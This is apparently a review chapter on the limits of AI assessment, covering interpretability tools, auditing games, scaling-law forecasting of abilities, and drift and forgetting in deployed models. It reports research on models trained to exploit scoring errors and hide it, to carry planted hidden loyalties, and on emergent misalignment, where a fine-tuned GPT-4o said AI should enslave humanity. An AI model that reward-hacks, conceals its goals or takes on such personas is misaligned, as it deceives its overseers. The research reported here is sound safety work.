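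The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge how likely each claim was to be true. Claude always saw the original conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, an "activation oracle" that answers questions about the model's internal activity, or a "natural-language autoencoder" that describes that activity in prose.

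None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues scored them by the chance that Opus would rate a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the prose descriptions. The researchers also had a model spend a night trying to improve how Opus used the tools, but this produced no gain.

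The tools mostly failed to connect causes with effects. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change. But among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the prose descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only three. The descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on those that changed the behaviour.

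This is strong evidence against using these three tools for this task, but the task is narrow. Lindsey and colleagues altered Haiku's internal activity, whereas the predictor here could only read the tools' output, because altering Gemma's activity would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test also left out behaviours that occurred less than 30% of the time, so it covers few of the rare failures that worry regulators. Opus already predicted fairly well from the conversation alone, so the tools could improve its predictions only by adding something that a capable reader would miss.

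Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Training greatly improved the predictions, but the models did no better than a different model trained on the same data about them. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models, even stronger ones. It is therefore unclear how much useful information a model has about itself that an outsider lacks.

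### Searching for planted faults

In both studies, the researchers knew which behaviour they were asking about. Before a release, an assessor also has to find behaviours that nobody has noticed. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another looks for it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This result is encouraging, but it can't show how much the weights themselves helped. Only one team lacked them, and a team that can search the training data may find the fault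 without understanding the network.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger, repeatable game with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They made 56 models by using several methods to plant 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

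The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue, and it needed no access to the weights. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession.

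In one case, a model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which drew its attention to features about regulation. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that needed no access to the weights. In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. It usually did so after making the model write messages as if it were the user, because many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic.

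These games probably make the internal tools look better than they would in practice. Narrowly training a model to have one odd behaviour often leaves traces that an auditor can look for, such as an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why such tools did well in earlier games but failed on Gemma's natural mistakes, which were caused by something in the prompt. Auditors in a game also know there is a fault to find, whereas in a real assessment there may be none, and someone would have to investigate all ten guesses.

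The evidence therefore supports using internal tools to explain some known behaviours much more than to predict unknown ones. Even for explanation, the tools may add less than their successes suggest. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four puzzles that other researchers had investigated with natural-language autoencoders. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data but not the replies. Given only a description of each puzzle, two older Claude models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The tools may still help researchers decide which guess is right.

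### Interpretability before release

Developers already use these methods to assess models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, has a long section on the model's internal activity. Researchers monitored this activity across many training transcripts, studied features linked to destructive actions and cover-ups, and looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

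Nobody has an independent way to check the tools' answers to questions like these. Karvonen and colleagues note the same difficulty in the system cards for two other Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, and observe that Anthropic hedges most of the examples. The tools' failures on cases that researchers can check are a reason to be cautious about their answers to these questions too.

Internal tools could affect a forecast more directly if they are used to suppress the features that represent a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos Preview. If a model behaves worse under such suppression, its ordinary test results may be too favourable, and a developer could delay its release even though it had passed every test.

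There is no sign that internal evidence of this kind determined how Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The company gave access only to a limited group of partners, for work on cyber defence. In its overview of the decision, it does not mention the work on internal activity. It says it limited access because the model, in testing, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Testers could have discovered this ability without looking inside the model.

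## Experiments on scale: can new abilities be foreseen?

Tests can reveal a model's abilities after training, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking, but a forecast made before training would give the developer time to prepare safeguards or call off the run. Developers can forecast quite precisely how well a larger model will predict text, but it is much less clear that they can forecast what the model will be able to do.

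### Loss as a power of compute

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 5%, the loss is 3.0. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text.

The average falls in a regular way as developers use more compute, and researchers call this relationship a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it the form

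L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss, C is the compute and b is negative. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other part, aCᵇ, shrinks by the same proportion each time compute grows tenfold. If b is −0.1, for example, it shrinks by 21% each time, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as much compute.

OpenAI estimated the three constants from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, the company very accurately predicted the model's final loss on computer code that was not in the training data.

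### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks. But regulators need to know about particular tasks, such as writing malware, and downstream performance (a model's score on actual tasks) can change much more suddenly than average loss, because any one task makes up a tiny part of the text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving these digits a 10% probability to giving them nearly 100%, its loss on them falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.000023, which is too little for someone watching the average to notice that the model has learned to add.

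*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's specific abilities to the weather on a given day, which is harder to predict than the average for a season. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Scores jumped similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, when guessing would score 25%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

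Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these emergent abilities and concluded that nobody could have predicted them simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. This leaves open whether someone could have predicted them another way. When the smaller models all score zero, their scores show no trend to extend, but their wrong answers may contain signs of progress.

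### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a sum with one wrong digit gets no marks, a model can improve from two correct digits out of five to four and still score zero. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

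| Chance that each step is right | Average number of right steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a fifth, but the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. When p is 0.50, only about one answer in a thousand is fully correct, so the model would probably score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability altogether.

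Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published jumps. They asked models in the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of fully correct answers rose suddenly with model size, but when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers instead, the improvement was smooth. By asking many more questions, they also found that even the smaller models did better than chance.

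Results from other models fitted the same explanation. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The researchers also created a jump on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and redraw pictures, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, the skill seemed to appear suddenly.

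Wei and colleagues had already noticed that strict scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities while their scores stayed close to chance. But these gains did not show at what scale the scores would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

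### Harms that need every step to succeed

According to an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer thinks people can perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Regulators have a further reason to hesitate, because many harms are all-or-nothing too. Suppose breaking into a company's network takes ten steps, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and getting hold of an administrator's password, and the attack fails if any step fails. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, the share of attacks it completes rises from 11% to 60%. For this kind of harm, the strict score measures the danger better than the smooth one. Snell, Wallace and colleagues similarly object in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities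 by Finetuning* (2024) that the measures that matter most for policy may themselves be discontinuous.

The smooth score is still useful as a warning. An assessor who tested the steps separately would find that the model already managed 80% of them while it still rarely completed an attack. But this works only if the assessor knows what the steps are, and small errors in the forecast for each step compound. If that forecast is 90%, give or take three percentage points, the forecast for a complete attack ranges from 25% to 48%.

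The chance of success can also rise without any change in the model. Suppose someone adds software that detects when a step fails and lets the model retry it once. If the second try has the same 80% chance of success, each step now succeeds 96% of the time, and the model completes 66% of its attacks instead of 11%. An assessor who tested the model without this software would badly underestimate the danger.

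One wrong answer about a drug dose can injure someone, so the average error rate is a better guide to this kind of harm than to harms that require a chain of successes, such as long, deliberate attacks. The argument about scoring is therefore more reassuring about simple mistakes than about such attacks.

### Jumps that remain under other measures

Later experiments also found jumps that persisted under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, using two continuous measures, one of which was the probability that a model gave to the correct choice. Both measures improved markedly only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues likewise found that a jump remained on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they used a probability-based measure.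 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

One reason may be that chance strongly affects what a model learns. A random seed (a number that starts the computer's random choices) determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell how much the result depended on the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly, although they had the same design and training data.

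As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a fairly steady improvement, depending on the seeds. The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the model's loss on its hardest digit, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

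They then tried something similar with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so they took finished models, replaced the weights in some of the final parts with random numbers, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies of the model with half a billion weights split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored 25% or more. All the copies with 1.5 billion weights scored around or above 25% on the same mixture. The split again remained under a continuous measure, but the distribution of the models' losses on the training text had a single smooth peak.

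This is good evidence that a smooth loss can hide two very different outcomes, but it comes from small models, and the partial reset only imitates a fresh training run. Much of the split in the Qwen experiment came from whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, a minor skill compared with planning a cyberattack. Nobody has trained a frontier model dozens of times to see whether its dangerous abilities vary this way.

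If they do, a forecast should give the probability that a model of a given size will have the ability, rather than the size at which it will appear. Running more small experiments would also give earlier warning. If one small run in ten shows the ability, a developer who trains three models has a 73% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need to train 29.

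Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of these sudden gains. They used Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved at many points in training. The study covered ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with a different random seed for each of the ten. In one task, a model had to continue a string of text that it had already seen once. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned earlier on average.

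The ability usually appeared within a short stretch of training, when parts of the model called attention heads learned which earlier tokens to use. For example, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another to copy a token from the earlier string. These attention patterns are "sparse" because only a few earlier tokens matter. To test whether the patterns caused the gain, Baherwani and colleagues took those of 16 heads from a copy of the model that could do the task and imposed them on the previous copy, which could not. That copy then gained most of the ability.

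An artificial task produced the same result. A small model had to predict digits that each depended on three of 16 earlier digits. Its loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly when its attention heads began attending to the right three. When the researchers built the correct pattern into the model's attention, it learned almost at once. This explanation is convincing for these simple tasks but less useful for forecasting, because the researchers had to take the attention patterns from a model that already had the ability.

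Some researchers now want to define emergence by such changes inside a model. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compact internal mechanism explains it, and note that nobody has checked most of the 137 abilities on a well-known list for such a mechanism. This standard is sensible for a scientific theory of emergence but less useful to a regulator, because a model that can plan an attack is dangerous whether or not its ability counts as emergent.

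### Forecasting scores on ordinary tests

Besides loss, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on most of HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute. It found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law much like the one for loss. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. Nearly all the predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

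OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because, to fit the curve, it needed problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore shows that developers can predict how much an existing ability will improve, even across a thousandfold increase in compute, but it doesn't show that they can predict a new ability.

Even existing abilities often improve irregularly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from loss. After a simple transformation of the loss, the relationship was close to a straight line for only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

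The trend also depended on choices that look unimportant. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers measure their loss on a separate text. On one conversational question-answering test, switching that text from web pages to computer code changed which training text seemed better. On a test of common sense, results rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used slightly different training and different numbers of answer choices.

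The 61% figure comes from 46 ordinary tests of language and knowledge, so it doesn't show what share of dangerous abilities will come as a surprise. A curve that isn't close to a straight line may also be predictable in some other way. Some of the irregularity comes from thin data. In one study, for instance, a reading test showed no trend because the models were too similar in loss, but a clear trend appeared in the study with a wider range. Still, the result means that a developer who wants to rely on a scaling law has to show that it holds for that task and that way of training.

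Forecasts are also less reliable across large gaps in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes forecasts of how often a model would pass a test, based on the known results of models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when those models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and unreliable when they had less. For a frontier model, a hundredth of the compute is still a very large training run.

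A later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), gives more hope for experiments on small models. Scaling laws often seem to fail in very small models, which the paper attributes to poor tuning by developers. Every training run needs settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights, and small models are very sensitive to them. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they found no usable scaling law. They found a rough one with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256, even though the smallest models had only 4 million weights and took less than an hour to train on one chip.

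Lourie and colleagues tested their law on a model with 268 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and they warn that small errors add up when the law is extrapolated further. The law also predicts loss rather than abilities. To connect the two, they rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss. This helps a developer choose between two designs, but not predict what a model with a lower loss than any existing one will be able to do.

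After further training, even loss can stop predicting ability, as Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 showed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) deals with this by estimating the upper limit of what models with a given amount of pretraining compute achieve after further training. An upper limit is more useful than an average to someone worried about misuse, but it is based on the training methods developers have tried so far, and models trained with a better method could exceed it.

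### Forecasting an ability that no model yet shows

One of the two main ways to get evidence from models that seem unable to do a task is to let them try many more times. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which can measure very low success rates and uses small models to predict the chance of solving each problem. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a normal test will give it a score of zero, but a tester who allows enough attempts can measure the rate and see whether it rises in the next model. The tester needs a reliable way to recognise a success, which is easy for a sum but hard for a plan to make a weapon.

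The other way is to give the models extra training on the task. Snell and colleagues took saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion weights, that did little or no better than chance on four standard tests. They fine-tuned the copies on different amounts of material from each test. With more examples, weaker copies started to do better than chance. The researchers described this with a formula,

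E(D) = k(log D)ᵅ + C

where D is the number of examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. They then followed the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might include in a prompt. This gave them a forecast of the loss at which a model would start to show the ability without any fine-tuning.

They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and all four were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then repeated the exercise with weaker copies to see how early a forecast could be made. For MMLU and a test of mathematical word problems, the method worked with about a quarter of the compute that the ability required, and for the other two tests with about half. The researchers also made a forecast for a set of hard programming problems, on which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion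 weights, scored 0.16%. They estimated that a version with about 325 billion weights would begin to solve them, but could not check this because no such version existed.

This is the most direct evidence that people can forecast a new ability, but the method provides little advance warning. Snell and colleagues contrast their factor of four with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved for abilities that small models already had. The method also needs a named task and training examples for it, and they caution that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

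If fine-tuning gives a weak model a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune that model can have the ability now, without waiting for a larger model. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to forecast the abilities of larger ones therefore also tests what users of that model could already do.

### The "unexpected capabilities problem"

Policy writers quickly adopted the idea of emergence. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that general-purpose models need special rules partly because of an "unexpected capabilities problem", meaning that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and undetected. They illustrated the problem with a chart of sudden jumps in ability and acknowledged that researchers disputed these jumps. They recommended risk assessments before training and before release, and advised developers to avoid large jumps in ability between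 model generations.

Foreseeing new abilities involves three questions with different answers: whether an ability will appear, when it will appear, and whether anyone will think to test for it.

Experts have sometimes underestimated which abilities larger models would gain. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design or training method was the cause. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and without the major changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested. Extrapolating from earlier models can also lead to underestimates. Performance on a test called Hindsight Neglect had worsened as models grew, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

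Predicting when an ability will appear is harder still. Even a correct forecast of the scale required would not give a date, because that scale depends on how people train and use the models. In one experiment described by Wei and colleagues, writing out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition in models with only 40 million weights. Without this help, GPT-3 needed 13 billion weights to begin doing three-digit sums. Better training methods also keep reducing the compute required. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that it falls to a quarter in 16 months. At that rate, a forecast that can be made with a quarter of the required compute gives at most about 16 months' warning, and less if developers also spend more on training.

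Abilities can therefore appear unpredictably, although some jumps would not have surprised anyone who had measured partial success, and fine-tuning can sometimes give a short warning of others. Both methods work only for abilities that somebody has already decided to measure.

An ability may also go unnoticed because no one thinks to test for it, a separate problem that the dispute over scoring hardly affects. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model could be good at so many tasks that testing them all is nearly impossible. Ganguli and colleagues note that an ability may stay unknown until a user happens to type something that brings it out. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Its developers had fine-tuned the model for role-playing, but players found that they could steer it to any subject and use almost all of GPT-3's abilities.

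People also find better ways to use a model after its release. For instance, they discovered that language models solve more problems when asked to reason step by step, and they connected models to calculators and search engines. Developers can detect some of these gains by repeating their tests whenever a better technique appears, but they will still miss any ability they don't test for, even if it has grown smoothly.

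## Experiments and field measurements: systems that change after assessment

Even if a developer foresees and tests every important ability of a model before release, the results describe the model only as it was when tested. Its weights, its stored memory or the environment it works in may change soon afterwards, and each kind of change affects the validity of the results in a different way.

### Four kinds of change

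Drift affects any model that stays in use for long. For example, a hospital may start to treat older patients or switch to a new laboratory.

As of late 2026, developers also routinely replace their models with new versions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released versions 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 of its Composer model. It built version 2.5 by training an existing open-weight model further on code, then applying reinforcement learning in simulated programming sessions, according to the news article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A developer who works this way can test each version before anyone uses it. Customers also make new versions by fine-tuning a model on examples from their own business.

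In other products, the weights stay fixed while a memory or a set of instructions grows. *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, an article in the newsletter Gradient Flow, describes this as the part of continual learning that is already arriving, because it is fairly cheap and people can inspect and reverse the changes. But people can't learn how the notes work together just by reading each one. If an assistant's memory could hold any combination of 30 notes, it would have over a billion possible states, and a developer who tested the assistant with an empty memory would have tested only one of them.

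Updating the weights from live use is less common. Spam filters have done it for years, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a new continual-learning feature for factory software that inspects products. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of learning after release. It regards routine weight updates as the harder step, because a company needs ways to keep out bad data, check that the model keeps its old skills and undo mistakes. Cursor already makes such updates to Composer.

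### How locked models go out of date

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how a locked model's error changes as the model ages. They tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets covering hospital waiting times, weather, flight delays and share prices, each spanning several years. In each trial they picked a date at random, trained a model on data from the year before it, and compared the model's error at that point with its error days or months later.

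Vela and colleagues found that accuracy declined as the models aged in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data. They had excluded records with sudden jumps and models that did not predict well at the start, so neither explains the decline. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed quickly. In a few cases the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew.

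The 91% figure counts small losses along with large ones, so it shows that ageing is common but not how severe it is. The sources are also narrow. Fifteen of the 32 datasets come from American airports and 11 from share prices, so many of them probably changed together.

Performance over time also depended on the choice of model. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. Someone monitoring only the data for drift could not have told which model was failing.

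### The Epic sepsis model

A model that does badly in use may have drifted, or it may never have worked as well as its developer believed. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers often grade such models by AUROC, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. When a team at the University of Michigan tested the model on patients admitted between December 2018 and October 2019, it scored 0.63. Scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

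The Michigan patients entered hospital soon after the model's release, so there had been little time for drift. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest faults in how Epic built and checked the model. It treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Epic had also checked the predictions against labels not based on clinical criteria. According to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, drift did later affect a widely used sepsis algorithm. This happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the algorithm produced more alerts and probably disrupted care.

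In 2022 Epic released a second version, which can learn from each hospital's own past patients. Epic's checks at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the developer's figures were fairly accurate. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

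Even with a good AUROC, most of the alerts would be false. If the University of Michigan set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it would flag about 188 of every 1,000 patients. Only about 25 of those would develop sepsis, and the model would miss another 16 patients who did. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would miss many more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have many more false alarms with Michigan's.

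By Epic's own count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, and so were not benefiting from the better one.

### What lasts and what fades in clinical models

In several newer studies, a model's ranking of patients stays accurate for longer than its calibration does. Suppose a model gives two patients risks of 10% and 20%, and better treatment has since halved everyone's risk. The model still ranks the patients correctly, but both estimates are twice as high as they should be.

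*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* describes this pattern in Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020. In the last fifth of the period, the model still ranked patients by risk well but predicted too many deaths. Hospitals can correct this kind of error by re-estimating the baseline risk. If the relationship between, say, age and death has changed, someone has to re-estimate the whole model, which is harder.

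Regular retraining can keep a model's calibration from getting worse. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a simulation in which a model predicted which children would need a hospital bed. The model's average calibration error was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 with none.

Calibration can also fail without an obvious change in the patients. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports that a model overestimated the risk of such thirst for 152 later patients, although they did not differ significantly from earlier ones in the outcome or in any of the model's six inputs. With so few patients, though, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Calibration can also fail because of changes in hospital routine, which *Validation is not enough* distinguishes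 from changes in the patients. For example, test results may reach the model later than they used to.

A model's ability to rank cases by risk also sometimes collapses. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, a model's AUROC fell from 0.924 on records from 2020–2023 to 0.586 on patients from 2024, when the share of highly resistant infections had halved. The later group had only 60 patients, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.70, but even 0.70 would be a large drop.

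Retraining is the obvious remedy for these problems, and it can work well. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of maintenance records from the German company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Methods designed for continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning or a separate model for each configuration. Learning about a new product can make a model worse at predicting faults in the old ones, a problem that these methods had to overcome and that locked models don't have.

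### Why learning one task can damage another

Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose a delivery firm's model adds some hours for a heavy parcel and some for a rural address. It was trained only on heavy parcels with rural addresses, which take four extra hours, and learned a weight of two hours for each factor. The firm then trains it on heavy parcels in towns, which take three extra hours. The weight for heavy parcels rises to three, but the rural weight stays at two because none of the new parcels has a rural address. The model now predicts five extra hours for heavy rural parcels, which still take four. Weights of three and one would fit both kinds of delivery.

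A large network shares its weights among far more tasks. The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones, but Han, Song and Park (2026) point out in *A Deafening Silence* that people who adapt a language model often can't get its original data. They traced much of the forgetting to the weights that score words that are rare in the new text. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%, so developers have to prevent this kind of damage during training.

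*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) looked for forgetting in real products by comparing almost 30 models with the versions they came from, using 12 public tests. Most had forgotten little or a moderate amount, much less than earlier research had suggested. Training models to follow instructions usually improved their mathematics, but some lost noticeably more of their knowledge of culture.

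Harmon and colleagues counted individual answers because an average can hide losses. If a model scores 70% before and after an update, it may have lost 10 correct answers in every 100 and gained 10 others. Some of those losses are due to chance. On a test with four options, a model that guesses when it lacks the answer would turn about 3 right answers in 100 into wrong ones by chance, leaving 7 losses that chance doesn't explain. Gains on other questions wouldn't help a doctor who relied on one of those 7 answers.

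The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. When both methods taught a new task equally well, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. How much the model forgot depended on how far its probabilities on the new task had moved from their original values. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so the model tends to settle on a solution close to its original behaviour.

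### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Further training can also add bad behaviour that has no obvious connection with the new task. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. The model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

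*Follow the Gradient* (2026) also describes two groups of comparison models. One learned from secure code, and the other from insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. Neither group showed the effect. The second group's result shows that exposure to insecure code is not enough to cause it. It seems to matter that the assistant gives people flawed code they did not ask for.

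An assessor would have had little reason to look for this, because the training data were about programming and a sensible test plan for the new model would have covered programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also made it broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

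Wang and colleagues attribute the result to "personas". Internet text includes many malicious and sarcastic characters, and a model learns to imitate them. Training on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including these characters, and the model then takes on the rest of their behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested this by altering sparse features inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Strengthening one "toxic persona" feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the misaligned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight models.

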